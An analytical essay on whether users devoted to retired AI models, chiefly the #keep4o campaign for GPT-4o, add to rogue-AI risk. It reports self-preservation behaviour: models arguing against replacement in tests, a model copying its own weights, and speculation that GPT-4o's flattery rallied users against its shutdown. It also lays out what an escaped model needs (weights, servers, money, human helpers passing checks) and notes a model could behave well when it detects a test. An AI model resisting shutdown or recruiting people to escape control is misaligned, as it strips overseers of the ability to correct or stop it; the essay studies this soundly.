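# Whether devoted users who keep AI models running add to the risk from rogue AI

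## The argument and the background it needs

Some people become so attached to one AI model that they campaign, pay or write software to keep it going after its developer withdraws it. They do so for the ordinary reason that they miss a companion or a tool that suited their work. One argument in AI safety is that such people could one day give a dangerous AI system the computers, money or protection it needs to survive outside human control. The question became concrete with GPT-4o, which OpenAI brought back in August 2025 after its users protested. Some of them now want a copy of the model itself, as ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported in October.

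A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A rogue AI is a misaligned system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. A model can be misaligned without being rogue, since its developer may still be able to switch it off. Devoted users matter to the argument only if they help a misaligned model become rogue.

### Models, weights and serving

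A language model such as GPT-4o is, physically, a very large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, explains how training produces them. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and the weights are the strengths of the connections. During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the model is trained, anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it without repeating any of this work.

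Serving, or inference, means running a trained model to answer requests. Training is a single large expense, but serving costs money for as long as anyone uses the model. The product people see is usually more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A user who says she wants GPT-4o back may therefore mean the weights, the app around them, or only the character she used to talk to.

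With a closed model, such as GPT-4o, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and users reach the model through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall open weights, because copies remain on private machines even if public hosting sites remove theirs. They add that safeguards are easier to remove and that the developer can no longer see how people use the model. In February 2026 they estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Closed weights could also be stolen or leaked, though no one had publicly confirmed a theft by December 2025.

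### What retirement removes

A developer retires a model by withdrawing it from its app, its API or both, usually without deleting it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number, while storing the weights costs little by comparison. A retired model can also remain available. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, kept it open to paying subscribers and, on request, to API users.

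OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but make no change to the API then. ITHome reported that the earliest API version of the model is due to close on 23 October, while other versions remain. Supporters have asked OpenAI to promise at least not to delete the weights, and it has not answered them.

So a closed model's survival as a file depends on its developer, and users lose only their access to it. If a campaign succeeds in bringing a model back to ChatGPT, the model runs on the developer's own hardware, where the developer can monitor it and switch it off again. The developer can't do this with a copy that a supporter runs on rented machines. Anyone making the argument about rogue AI has to specify which case they mean, and careless versions of the argument confuse the two.

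### How a rogue AI is supposed to come about

A threat model describes, step by step, how a harm could come about and what each step requires. This lets a critic challenge one step without having to settle the rest.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, gave an early and fairly formal version of the argument in his essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His definition is based on possible harm and the one used here on loss of control, so a system could meet either without the other. Bengio started from the hypothesis that brains are biological machines, which would make human-level intelligence possible in a computer. A computer with human-level learning abilities would then overtake people, partly because it could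 copy itself to other machines and pool what the copies learned. If such a system pursued goals of its own, and those goals did not guarantee human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm wherever people competed with it for resources or stood in its way. Bengio conceded that this harm was not certain, but he argued that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough, and that a large difference in power would amplify even a slight misalignment.

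He considered several ways people might come to build a rogue AI. Somebody might build one on purpose, out of hatred or delusion. A company or an army might give an agent a goal that seems safe and find that it takes harmful intermediate steps, such as seizing more computing power. Competition might favour ever more autonomous systems until one emerged whose dominant goal was its own survival. None of these routes involves devoted fans, whose role in the argument is to keep a rogue AI running rather than to build it. He came closest to that argument when he warned that a rogue AI without a robotic body could do its damage by manipulating people, and that we should stay away from systems that look and behave like humans because they could fool and influence us.

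Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must have the capabilities to undermine control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. They write that as people form stronger emotional attachments to AI systems, some may try to remove restrictions on those systems for ethical reasons, though there is significant uncertainty about how common such motives are and whether these people could direct future systems to undermine control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes loss of control that results when people deliberately release highly agentic systems, which act on their own over many steps.

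Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some of those Bengio and colleagues survey find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

An obvious objection is that people can unplug the servers. The usual answer is that a rogue system would look for machines its opponents do not know about or cannot reach. A human helper could provide them by renting servers in his own name. The hosting company would see an ordinary customer, and no paperwork would connect the machines to an AI system. He might help because the system deceived, threatened or paid him, or because he was fond of it.

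The servers matter because a capable system could use them to earn money and rent many more. Suppose, for illustration, that training a human-level system took 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for one year. A workforce of that size would be formidable even if no copy were smarter than a person. A supporter who keeps one copy running on rented servers adds nothing on that scale, so if his help is dangerous, it is because the system could use those servers to expand.

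### What a rogue model would need

Put together, these accounts give a short list of requirements.

- Its own weights, on a machine its developer does not control. An open-weight model meets this from the day of its release. A closed one needs a leak, a theft, a decision to publish, or the ability to copy itself out. In at least one laboratory study, Bengio and colleagues note, a model did copy what the researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server.
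- Hardware. The largest models do not fit on an ordinary computer, and one slow copy is not much of a threat.
- Money, for as long as the hardware runs.
- Access to the world: an internet connection, accounts, software tools, people who will carry out tasks. Permission to execute code or move funds belongs here too.
- Freedom from shutdown, whether because nobody can find the copies, because there are too many of them, or because whoever could switch the system off declines to.

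What a model has from this list depends largely on where it runs. A model that its developer still runs already has hardware and funding, and often some access to the world, but the developer can take all of it away. A copy on a supporter's machine is safer from the developer but has less of almost everything else. Hosting and money would therefore help an escaped model, while public pressure could help only a model that its developer still runs.

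The most specific evidence that human help could fill a gap in models' abilities comes from February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably complete key parts of self-replication. Their example was passing the identity checks required to buy cloud computing, which anyone with a passport and a bank card can pass. This supports the argument, but it describes a weakness of models tested by early 2026, and weaknesses of this kind have tended not to last. The helper also need not be a devoted user, since a stranger hired for an afternoon could pass the same checks.

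### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some users become devoted to particular models.
2. Some of those users will bear costs to keep a model running.
3. What they supply is something a rogue model needs and would otherwise lack.
4. A model that attracts such devotion may be both misaligned and capable.
5. Its supporters would not withdraw in time once its conduct became clear.

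Hardly anyone disputes that some users are devoted to AI models. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of GPT-4o that some subscribers preferred the model's warmth, although OpenAI also put the share of users who still chose it each day at 0.1%. Some users will clearly also exert themselves for a model. Fans had already saved GPT-4o once, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Fortune* shortly before its retirement. But premise 2 covers a wide range of burdens. Signing a petition takes a minute, while hosting a large model may cost more than a household earns, so evidence that users will take on small burdens is weak evidence that they will take on large ones.

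Premise 3 contains two claims. The first is that users give a rogue model something useful. The second, which is easy to overlook, is that the model could not have got it elsewhere, or at least not so soon or so safely. Counterfactual contribution is the difference user support makes compared with what would have happened without it.

Premise 4 requires a single model to inspire devotion, be misaligned, and be capable enough to do serious harm. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents acted outside what their developers had authorised, some of them on the open web, so the premise is not purely speculative. This does not establish whether the agents that misbehave are also the ones people fall in love with. Some evidence on that question comes from Claude Opus 4, a model sold as a conversational assistant. Anthropic reported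 that in fictional test scenarios it argued against its own replacement, mostly by ethical means, but engaged in "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left it no ethical options.

None of the premises requires a model to plan its own rescue. A model could win supporters simply because its training made it agreeable, and their help would be just as real. Premise 5 depends on the definition of a rogue AI. However objectionable its goals, a copy is under a person's control, and so is not rogue, as long as the supporter hosting it can switch it off and would do so. It becomes rogue when he can no longer switch it off, or when he refuses to and the system in practice runs itself. The words "in time" also matter, because someone who posts the weights on a public site may regret it within the hour and be unable to undo it.

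### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from the same argument. The weak one is that user support raises the risk from rogue AI somewhat, and the strong one is that user support is a main route to catastrophe.

A rough formula shows how they differ. Let *p* be the chance that a following forms around some model and will bear real costs for it (premises 1 and 2), *q* the chance that this model is misaligned and capable (premise 4), and *s* the chance that its supporters hold on too long (premise 5). Let *h* be the chance of catastrophe given all that, and *h₀* the chance that the same model would cause one without their help. Then

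added risk ≈ *p* × *q* × *s* × (*h* − *h₀*).

The term in brackets represents premise 3. With invented figures of 0.5 for *p*, 0.1 for *q*, 0.5 for *s* and 0.02 for the term in brackets, the added risk is 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If the total risk from rogue AI were 5%, user support would account for a hundredth of it. Someone who accepted those numbers should reject the strong conclusion but accept the weak one, because one in 2,000 is a large added risk when the harm is a catastrophe.

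The weak conclusion needs all five premises, but only in a mild form. One wealthy or skilled supporter may be enough, as may one instance of help that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The strong conclusion needs each premise to hold widely. Followings must form repeatedly around capable models, their help must be decisive, and many supporters must stay loyal after the harm is plain. It also needs a claim that is not among the five premises, that the other routes matter less. Those routes include theft by criminals or states, a system that copies itself out unaided, and people who build a dangerous system on purpose.

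The bracket can shrink to almost nothing in two cases. If a model is too weak to do great harm even with help, *h* is close to zero. If it is strong enough to find its own servers and money, *h₀* is nearly as high as *h*, and its fans make little difference. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore in tension, because a more capable model is less likely to lack what a fan could give. User support can change the outcome only for models between these extremes, and the width of that range matters more to the argument than how fervent the supporters are.

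Even if devoted users add only a little risk, the subject would still matter, because small risks can add up. Bengio and colleagues make this point about open-weight releases. Policymakers can judge each release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Each addition may look acceptable alone, but a series of them can compound into a substantial increase.

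## What users did to keep GPT-4o, and whether the model had a part in it

The #keep4o campaign to save GPT-4o is a well-documented example of what the first two premises describe, users' devotion to a model and their willingness to make sacrifices for it. The campaign succeeded once, in August 2025, and has failed since. Some critics think GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown on that occasion, which would make the case more worrying than an ordinary consumer protest.

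### Fourteen months of campaigning

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of users' campaign to keep the model. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Many users complained in a Reddit question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was stupider. He soon told Plus subscribers that they could continue to choose GPT-4o, and it was back within days. According to ITHome, he added that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep older models.

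OpenAI later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. It did not say how long this reprieve would last, but campaigners came to believe they had been promised more. According to the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), Altman said in a livestream on 29 October 2025 that there were "no plans to sunset 4o".

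By then users had a second grievance. In late September they noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered with a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. People who used GPT-4o as a companion spent much of their time on such topics, so OpenAI could partly withhold the model from them while still offering it on the menu.

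On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in about two weeks, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It said that newer models now had the personality and customisation people had asked for, and that 0.1% of users used GPT-4o each day. The #keep4o movement called the 0.1% figure a "manufactured statistic", arguing that OpenAI had divided by roughly 800 million users, most of them on the free plan, where nobody could select GPT-4o. A petition of 2 February added that ChatGPT had for months been switching people to GPT-5 automatically, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand.

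These are fair objections to what the figure implies, but they do not show that the figure is false. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which users it counted. If the total was 800 million, 0.1% is still 800,000 people a day, which is consistent with the campaigners' claim to speak for hundreds of thousands of subscribers.

The campaign grew quickly after the announcement. Supporters revived a petition from April 2025, before the first removal, and took it past 20,000 signatures. Some posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions. On 10 February the movement demanded access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the text-only weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a signed apology, and it threatened a mass cancellation if OpenAI refused. OpenAI removed the model on 13 February as planned. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could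 still use it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose.

On 28 February, just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought placards and several hundred paper cranes, and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them.

The campaign continued in late July, when a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that would let anyone use and modify them. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI's own safety assessment of August 2024 had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, though that assessment was seven months older than the version the coalition wanted released. If OpenAI was not ready to decide, the coalition asked it at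 least to promise not to delete the model.

On 7 October a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed a general policy for archiving retired models. OpenAI would release the finished weights under a suitable licence but keep its training data, methods and internal tools private. It would no longer have to serve the models.

Supporters asked less of OpenAI in their later appeals. ITHome describes this as a retreat in which they asked first for the model's return, then for its weights, and finally for a promise not to delete it. These stages overlapped, though, because the February press release included requests for both access and weights.

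### What became of the API versions

OpenAI is also ending access to GPT-4o through its API. The earliest version, from May 2024, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026. On 14 October, a week after BlueBeba's proposal, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the two remaining dated versions, from August and November 2024, on 14 January 2027.

That is three months' notice, although OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. By mid-November the May 2024 version was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI probably shut it down on schedule, though its page does not confirm this. OpenAI also says there that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so a customer with enough money might keep GPT-4o running on OpenAI's terms.

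Many supporters had probably lost the version they cared about long before. During 2025 the GPT-4o in ChatGPT differed from the dated versions, and developers could reach it only under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI removed that option on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Wu notes that OpenAI has never released a fixed copy of the ChatGPT version. Anyone who has paid for GPT-4o through the API since then has been using a model from 2024, which may be why the July coalition specifically asked for the March 2025 weights.

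### What the counts can show

The three numbers people quote most often measure different things.

| Action | Began or took place | People | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition to keep GPT-4o | April 2025 | 23,930 signatures | A place in ChatGPT and the API |
| Petition to release GPT-4o | 2 February 2026 | 472 signatures | Weights and architecture, for non-commercial research |
| Vigil in San Francisco | 28 February 2026 | A little over 30 present | The return of the model |

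About fifty times as many people had signed the petition for access as the one for the weights, according to ITHome's counts from October 2026. The two were equally easy to sign, so effort can't explain the gap. Timing surely explains part of it, because the access petition began ten months earlier and was the one supporters revived in January. But most people also have no use for the weights of a large model, since they couldn't run it, and what they miss is being able to pick the model from a menu.

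Signatures are poor evidence of anything stronger. A signature from April 2025 still counts even if the signer has since switched to another model. But 23,930 is only 3% of 800,000, so if the campaigners' figure of 800,000 is right, most of the people who chose GPT-4o never signed, and some of them may have cared a good deal. Only people who could get to San Francisco on a particular day could attend the vigil.

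None of the counts would reveal one rich or technically skilled supporter working quietly, and one such person may be enough for the weak conclusion to hold. A petition can't show what fans would do if more were asked of them, so it is hard to tell how much the small turnouts count against their commitment.

### Who was posting, and what they wanted

Two studies have looked at the campaign's posts on X. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 public English-language posts, including replies, from 381 accounts. These were all the posts that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and brought it back. Two researchers read them all, developed ten labels from what users had written, and each applied the labels to the whole set. A post could carry several labels, and Lai counted a label only where both researchers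 had assigned it.

In 33.0% of posts, the writer treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, either expressing feelings towards it or expecting it to understand them. This was the most common of the ten labels. In 22.5% of posts, the writer described it as a companion, and only 3.7% were about productivity. One user who had named the model wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." More than half of the posts had none of the ten labels.

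Lai also gives two broad totals, about 27% of posts for emotional attachment and 13% for practical dependence. The emotional attachment total can't include the most common label, which alone covers 33% of posts. Most of the practical dependence total seems to come from posts about feeling respected and understood, since so few mentioned productivity. The gap between emotional attachment and practical dependence was therefore probably wider than the totals suggest.

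Lai then asked why private disappointment became a public protest. Posts that complained of losing a choice used the language of rights more often than other posts did (27.7% versus 14.9%). Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", 51.6% used it. Lai treats these figures as associations, and the last as only suggestive. The #keep4o movement cited the same numbers as proof that the uprising was "mathematically predictable". It also credited the study with establishing a "neurological" bereavement, though Lai examined only posts and made no neurological measurements.

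The study is limited to nine days, one language and one platform. Ten accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts, and one account wrote 79 posts. Lai did not filter out automated accounts. Every post carried the campaign's hashtag, so the percentages describe campaigners rather than GPT-4o's users in general, most of whom may have been mildly annoyed or may not have noticed. People who write for an audience may also overstate their grief.

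Wu covers a longer period, up to the end of March 2026, and includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that stated a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. (A post could give two reasons.) While 11,613 posts asked for access, only 976 asked for long-term preservation, open weights or some other means of independent use. The petitions showed a similar but more lopsided pattern.

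These figures are rough because Wu had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, sort the posts, and the checks on its work are unfinished. So far, one person has recoded the reasons in a sample of 200 posts. Nobody has done the same check on the coding of demands, which produced the 976 figure.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of psychological safety across GPT models, takes a harsher view, treating the movement as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. The posts fit that description only in part, since a person can grieve for a model and also be right that its replacement does her work less well.

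### Whether GPT-4o resisted shutdown

The claim rests on the events of August 2025, when a real withdrawal was reversed. Models have argued or schemed against their replacement in laboratory tests, but those scenarios were fictional. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that a critic named Terre saw the users' movement as evidence of a fault in the model. He argued that it had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it shaped their behaviour in ways that worked against its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a similar warning from an unnamed researcher, who may be Terre.

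User protests alone can't establish that GPT-4o resisted shutdown. Viewers also campaign to save cancelled television series, and nobody concludes that the series resisted cancellation. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "resisted shutdown" to mean at least four different things.

On the most alarming interpretation, GPT-4o had a goal of staying in service, recognised that users could help, and deliberately tried to win their support in many separate conversations. The copies would not have needed to communicate, because they all ran on the same weights and would have shared any disposition in them. But neither Lai nor Wu examined what the model said to its users. Some people who say that GPT-4o resisted shutdown also concede, when pressed, that they suspect a simpler cause.

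The simpler explanation is flattery. Training made GPT-4o agreeable, and people liked it and objected when they lost it. This could have happened without any person or the model itself thinking about the model's survival. In April 2025, OpenAI had already withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o praise almost anything users said, including plainly dangerous decisions.

Campaigners resent this explanation, with some reason, because people also protest when they lose something that was good for them. In the #keep4o movement's own survey of 604 users, 75% reported that GPT-4o had increased their contact with other people. The movement surveyed its own supporters, so we can't tell from this how common that is. But the protest would look much the same whether the model had flattered its users or helped them, so wanting a model back doesn't prove that someone was manipulated.

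The model may instead have helped with the campaign without planning anything. If a user told GPT-4o that she was upset about its retirement, it might agree with her, suggest a petition and draft the text, just as it would if she wanted to save a library. Thousands of conversations like this could produce what looks like a coordinated campaign. The model's part may also have varied between conversations. It might have urged a user to write to OpenAI's researchers if he had coaxed it into playing a character afraid of deletion, while in other conversations the subject may never have come up.

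The style of the campaign's posts is weak evidence that GPT-4o had a part in the campaign. Some observers believe they recognise the model's prose, but any chatbot can draft a petition, and people pick up the phrases of a model they talk to every day. Even if GPT-4o did polish a letter, the user may have thought of sending it.

The timing also makes it less likely that GPT-4o's help explains users' one success. Most ChatGPT users had no access to the model during the protest that brought it back, between its removal on 7 August and its return a few days later. They could have used another model, and GPT-4o may have encouraged them before it was removed.

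Something similar may have happened in February. The #keep4o movement claims that after the January announcement OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the change to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial". If so, the model had instructions to help reconcile users to its retirement during its last two weeks in ChatGPT. Even so, Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement.

### Selection without a plan

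The last possibility, which is compatible with all the others, is a selection effect. If developers tend to keep models that happen to win defenders in service longer than other models, the models in service will increasingly be ones that win defenders, regardless of their internal workings.

In an example with invented rates, a company runs ten models, two of which have followings. Each year it withdraws half of the models without a following but only a quarter of those with one. After three years, it has on average 8 × 0.5³ = 1 model without a following and 2 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.84 with one. The share of models with followings has risen from 20% to about 46%, although no model did anything to cause this.

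GPT-4o's history gives this idea mixed support. Its supporters won it about six more months in ChatGPT but had no visible effect on its retirement dates after that. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, although nobody held vigils for those models, and its last API versions are due to close on the same day as GPT-4.1. A model that inspires devotion may also attract lawsuits, and these put pressure on OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. Families began suing the company in August 2025, and the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits that followed in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations.

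Selection could have a longer-lasting effect through a model's successors. In biology, a trait spreads only if offspring inherit it. An AI developer can pass on a trait by building whatever people liked about one model into the next. OpenAI states that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and their new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So OpenAI tried to pass on the quality that had won GPT-4o its defenders, even as it withdrew the model. Whether it succeeded is less clear, since the campaigners found GPT-5.1 colder.

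### How one could tell

The best evidence would be users' conversations with GPT-4o, which OpenAI holds and outsiders can't see. They would show who first mentioned the retirement, who first suggested doing something about it, and whether the model kept returning to the subject after the user had dropped it. If interviews showed that many active campaigners had never discussed the retirement with GPT-4o, then neither planning nor assistance by the model could explain much of what they did.

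A researcher could also run an experiment in which she tells the model that it is about to be retired and then plays several users. One wants help with a petition to save it. Another is glad to see it go and wants help with a letter thanking OpenAI. A third asks for a recipe. If the model simply supports whatever people want, it should write the petition and the letter equally well and give the third user his recipe. If it is trying to survive, it should do worse on the letter or bring up its retirement when asked for the recipe. She would then repeat the test with a notice about another model's retirement, to check whether any difference comes from self-preservation or a general dislike of shutting models down.

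A model capable enough to plan might also recognise this test and behave well in it, so a clean result would mean less for a stronger model than for GPT-4o. Outsiders can run the test on the 2024 versions only until 14 January 2027, unless they arrange dedicated capacity. They can no longer test the 2025 version that people had in ChatGPT, but OpenAI still could if it has kept the weights.

Selection can't be confirmed from a single model. Confirming it would require comparing how long models with and without devoted users stay in service, after allowing for their cost and quality, and there are too few cases for that so far.

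Most of the campaigners wanted OpenAI to keep running GPT-4o on its own servers. A model that planned to escape its developer would try to get its weights copied to someone else's machine, and relatively few supporters asked for that. Their requests are therefore slight evidence against a plan to escape, but not against a more modest plan to remain in service, which would have led to the same petition.

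### Why the threat model may not need intent

The simplest explanation of what happened with GPT-4o is that the model flattered its users and perhaps helped them with some drafting. The case still bears on rogue AI, because none of the five premises requires the model to have a plan, and whether a model planned a delay doesn't affect how long the delay lasts.

A model's intent matters more for the kind of help it gets. People who act out of affection ask for what they miss, and GPT-4o's supporters missed a model in an app. A model with a plan could direct the same people towards what it needed, such as rented servers or a copy of its weights. It could tell different people different things, and try something else when a petition failed. When devotion arises by accident, the model isn't directing its users, so they are more likely to help keep it on its developer's machines than to help move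 it elsewhere.

A following might also form by accident around a harmless and agreeable model, and a later model with aims of its own might then use it, particularly if the developer presents the new model as the old one's successor. The later model could learn the method from the public text it is trained on, which now includes tens of thousands of posts by people who wanted GPT-4o back and many accounts of how they got it back in August 2025.

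## What users can keep: access, weights, a persona or an imitation

People who talk about keeping GPT-4o alive may mean any of four things. Users may keep access because the developer continues to serve the model. Someone may obtain the weights and run them. Users may keep a persona by writing down the character they talked to and having another model play it. Or they may make an imitation by training another model on the old one's replies until it sounds like the original. Any of these might console someone who misses a companion. But a rogue AI needs its own weights on a machine its developer does not control, so the argument that devoted users add to the risk depends on which of the four they can get.

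| What people keep | Who controls it | Who can switch it off | Do the original's abilities survive? | Do its learned goals survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer | The developer | Yes, while the version stays the same | Yes, while the version stays the same |
| Weights | Whoever holds a copy | Each holder, but only his own copy | Yes | Yes, unless a holder retrains the model |
| Persona as text | The user and whoever runs the new model | Either of them | No | Only goals the text expresses, if the new model acts on them |
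| Imitation | Whoever trains or hosts it | Whoever hosts it | Mostly not | Those visible in the training examples; hidden ones weakly, if at all |

"Learned goals" here covers any disposition that training put into the weights, whether or not anyone meant it to.

### Access to a changing model

Access preserves a model only as long as the developer doesn't change or remove it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of how people react when AI companions change or vanish, distinguishes events that remove a companion from events that change the model behind it. In four of the events it covers, the model changed while users could still open the same companion. One was the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users more.

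Users notice such changes, or believe they do. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, 22% of the discussions about models included complaints that a companion's personality had drifted within a single version. Replies also vary by chance, so these complaints can't show that OpenAI had altered anything, and users have no way to check. If a campaign wins back access, users can again select the model by name, but the developer decides what runs under that name.

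### Why the weights come first

Supporters can't run a model without its weights. A rich supporter could rent enough hardware for a very large model, but no hosting company can sell him GPT-4o, because OpenAI has never published the weights. Closed weights are therefore the first barrier to running the model independently. Having more supporters, money or engineering skill doesn't help them get past it, unless one of them works where OpenAI keeps the weights.

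An open release would remove the barrier, and the July coalition asked for one. A leak would also remove it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted them publicly, and people outside the programme were soon running and modifying them.

LLaMA's leak is an imperfect precedent for GPT-4o. Meta had already sent LLaMA's weights to outsiders, any of whom could have passed them on. OpenAI has announced no such programme for GPT-4o, so a leak would probably have to come from a smaller group of people or from a break-in. LLaMA also leaked before anyone had time to grow attached to it, so its leak doesn't show that devoted users could get a model's weights out.

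A developer that releases a model chooses the version, can test it first, and can license ordinary companies to host it. If the model leaked instead, reputable hosts would have legal reasons to refuse it, and supporters would have to find machines themselves.

### A character that outlasts its model

People who don't have the weights can still save a description of the persona. Few of those who campaigned for GPT-4o seem to have seen this as a solution. Of the 57,419 posts that Wu could interpret, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives or moving elsewhere. Lai found that users who had named their companion often tied its identity to GPT-4o itself rather than to ChatGPT's interface.

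The case of Sydney shows what a description can preserve. Sydney was the internal name of a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that became famous in early 2023 for its seeming sincerity and its odd relationship with people. Within weeks, Microsoft changed the product so that users could no longer call up the character. By then its conversations had spread through blogs and newspapers, and from there into the training data of later models. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, had 12 models write fables for children. They gave the models the leaked original Bing instructions, the single line "You are Sydney", or no persona, and collected 4,536 texts.

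They do not claim to have revived the original Sydney, which ran on versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 that outsiders can no longer use. Even the original instructions can't recreate it on the versions that remain. How a model responded to those instructions also depended on its training. Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet replied that it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the fable.

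The original Sydney often repeated a phrase several times with small changes, probably because Microsoft had badly configured the step that picks each next word. Milička and Bednářová did find the same repetition in newer models given only the one-line instruction, although these models have no such fault. The newer models had presumably learned it from text, as part of how Sydney writes. A new model may likewise perfectly reproduce a character's pleas to stay alive, and this would not be evidence for or against the old model having had a goal of surviving.

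### Seeds and spores

Some users deliberately move characters between models. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 essay. She went through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, looking for people who posted on behalf of an AI character they believed had awakened. She named these characters Spiral Personas after a symbol that recurs in their writing. She found almost none before January 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April.

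A seed, in her terms, is a short prompt that people share to bring out this kind of character in a new conversation. She tried a few on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. A spore is a fuller collection of information about one character, which a user saves so that the character can reappear later or on another model. Users share detailed guides to making spores, which people without technical skills can follow. Most users keep their spores to themselves, but some publish them.

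According to Lopez, GPT-4o started the vast majority of cases, while most other large models could sustain a character once it existed. Users fairly commonly moved a character to another model, and she had the impression that the AI had often suggested the move. In *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update for the non-profit CivAI, she lists Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude among the destinations.

A reader of the original essay described doing this himself. He condensed his character into a short text because a full transcript took up too much of what a model can read at once. He reported that the text brought back the same character on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, tended to stop playing the character. He also described having grandiose delusions and sleeping little for months during this period, so his judgement that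 the character was the same is weak evidence.

### How much the cases show

When a reader asked Lopez for numbers, she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and estimated that between about 2,000 and some tens of thousands of people were involved. Her cases are good evidence that people save characters as text and load them into other models, since the users posted the texts and said what they were doing. The cases don't reliably show how often this happens, because she searched for a pattern in public posts. She would have missed anyone who moved a companion privately, and people who publish manifestos are probably unusual among companion users.

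Her claim about GPT-4o also needs a correction for how many people used it. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model throughout the period when the cases appeared, so most of them would have begun with it even if it had been no more prone to this than its rivals. But it had been the default since May 2024, and the cases multiplied only the following spring, which suggests that the updates of those months mattered. Lopez suspects an update of 27 March 2025, and possibly the feature of 10 April that let ChatGPT draw on past conversations.

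She is least able to say whether the user or the model first suggested a move, which she usually could not see because she had few transcripts. In 2025 she called the users' projects, such as spreading seeds or campaigning for AI rights, a very consistent development, but in the CivAI update she found them in about 30% of cases.

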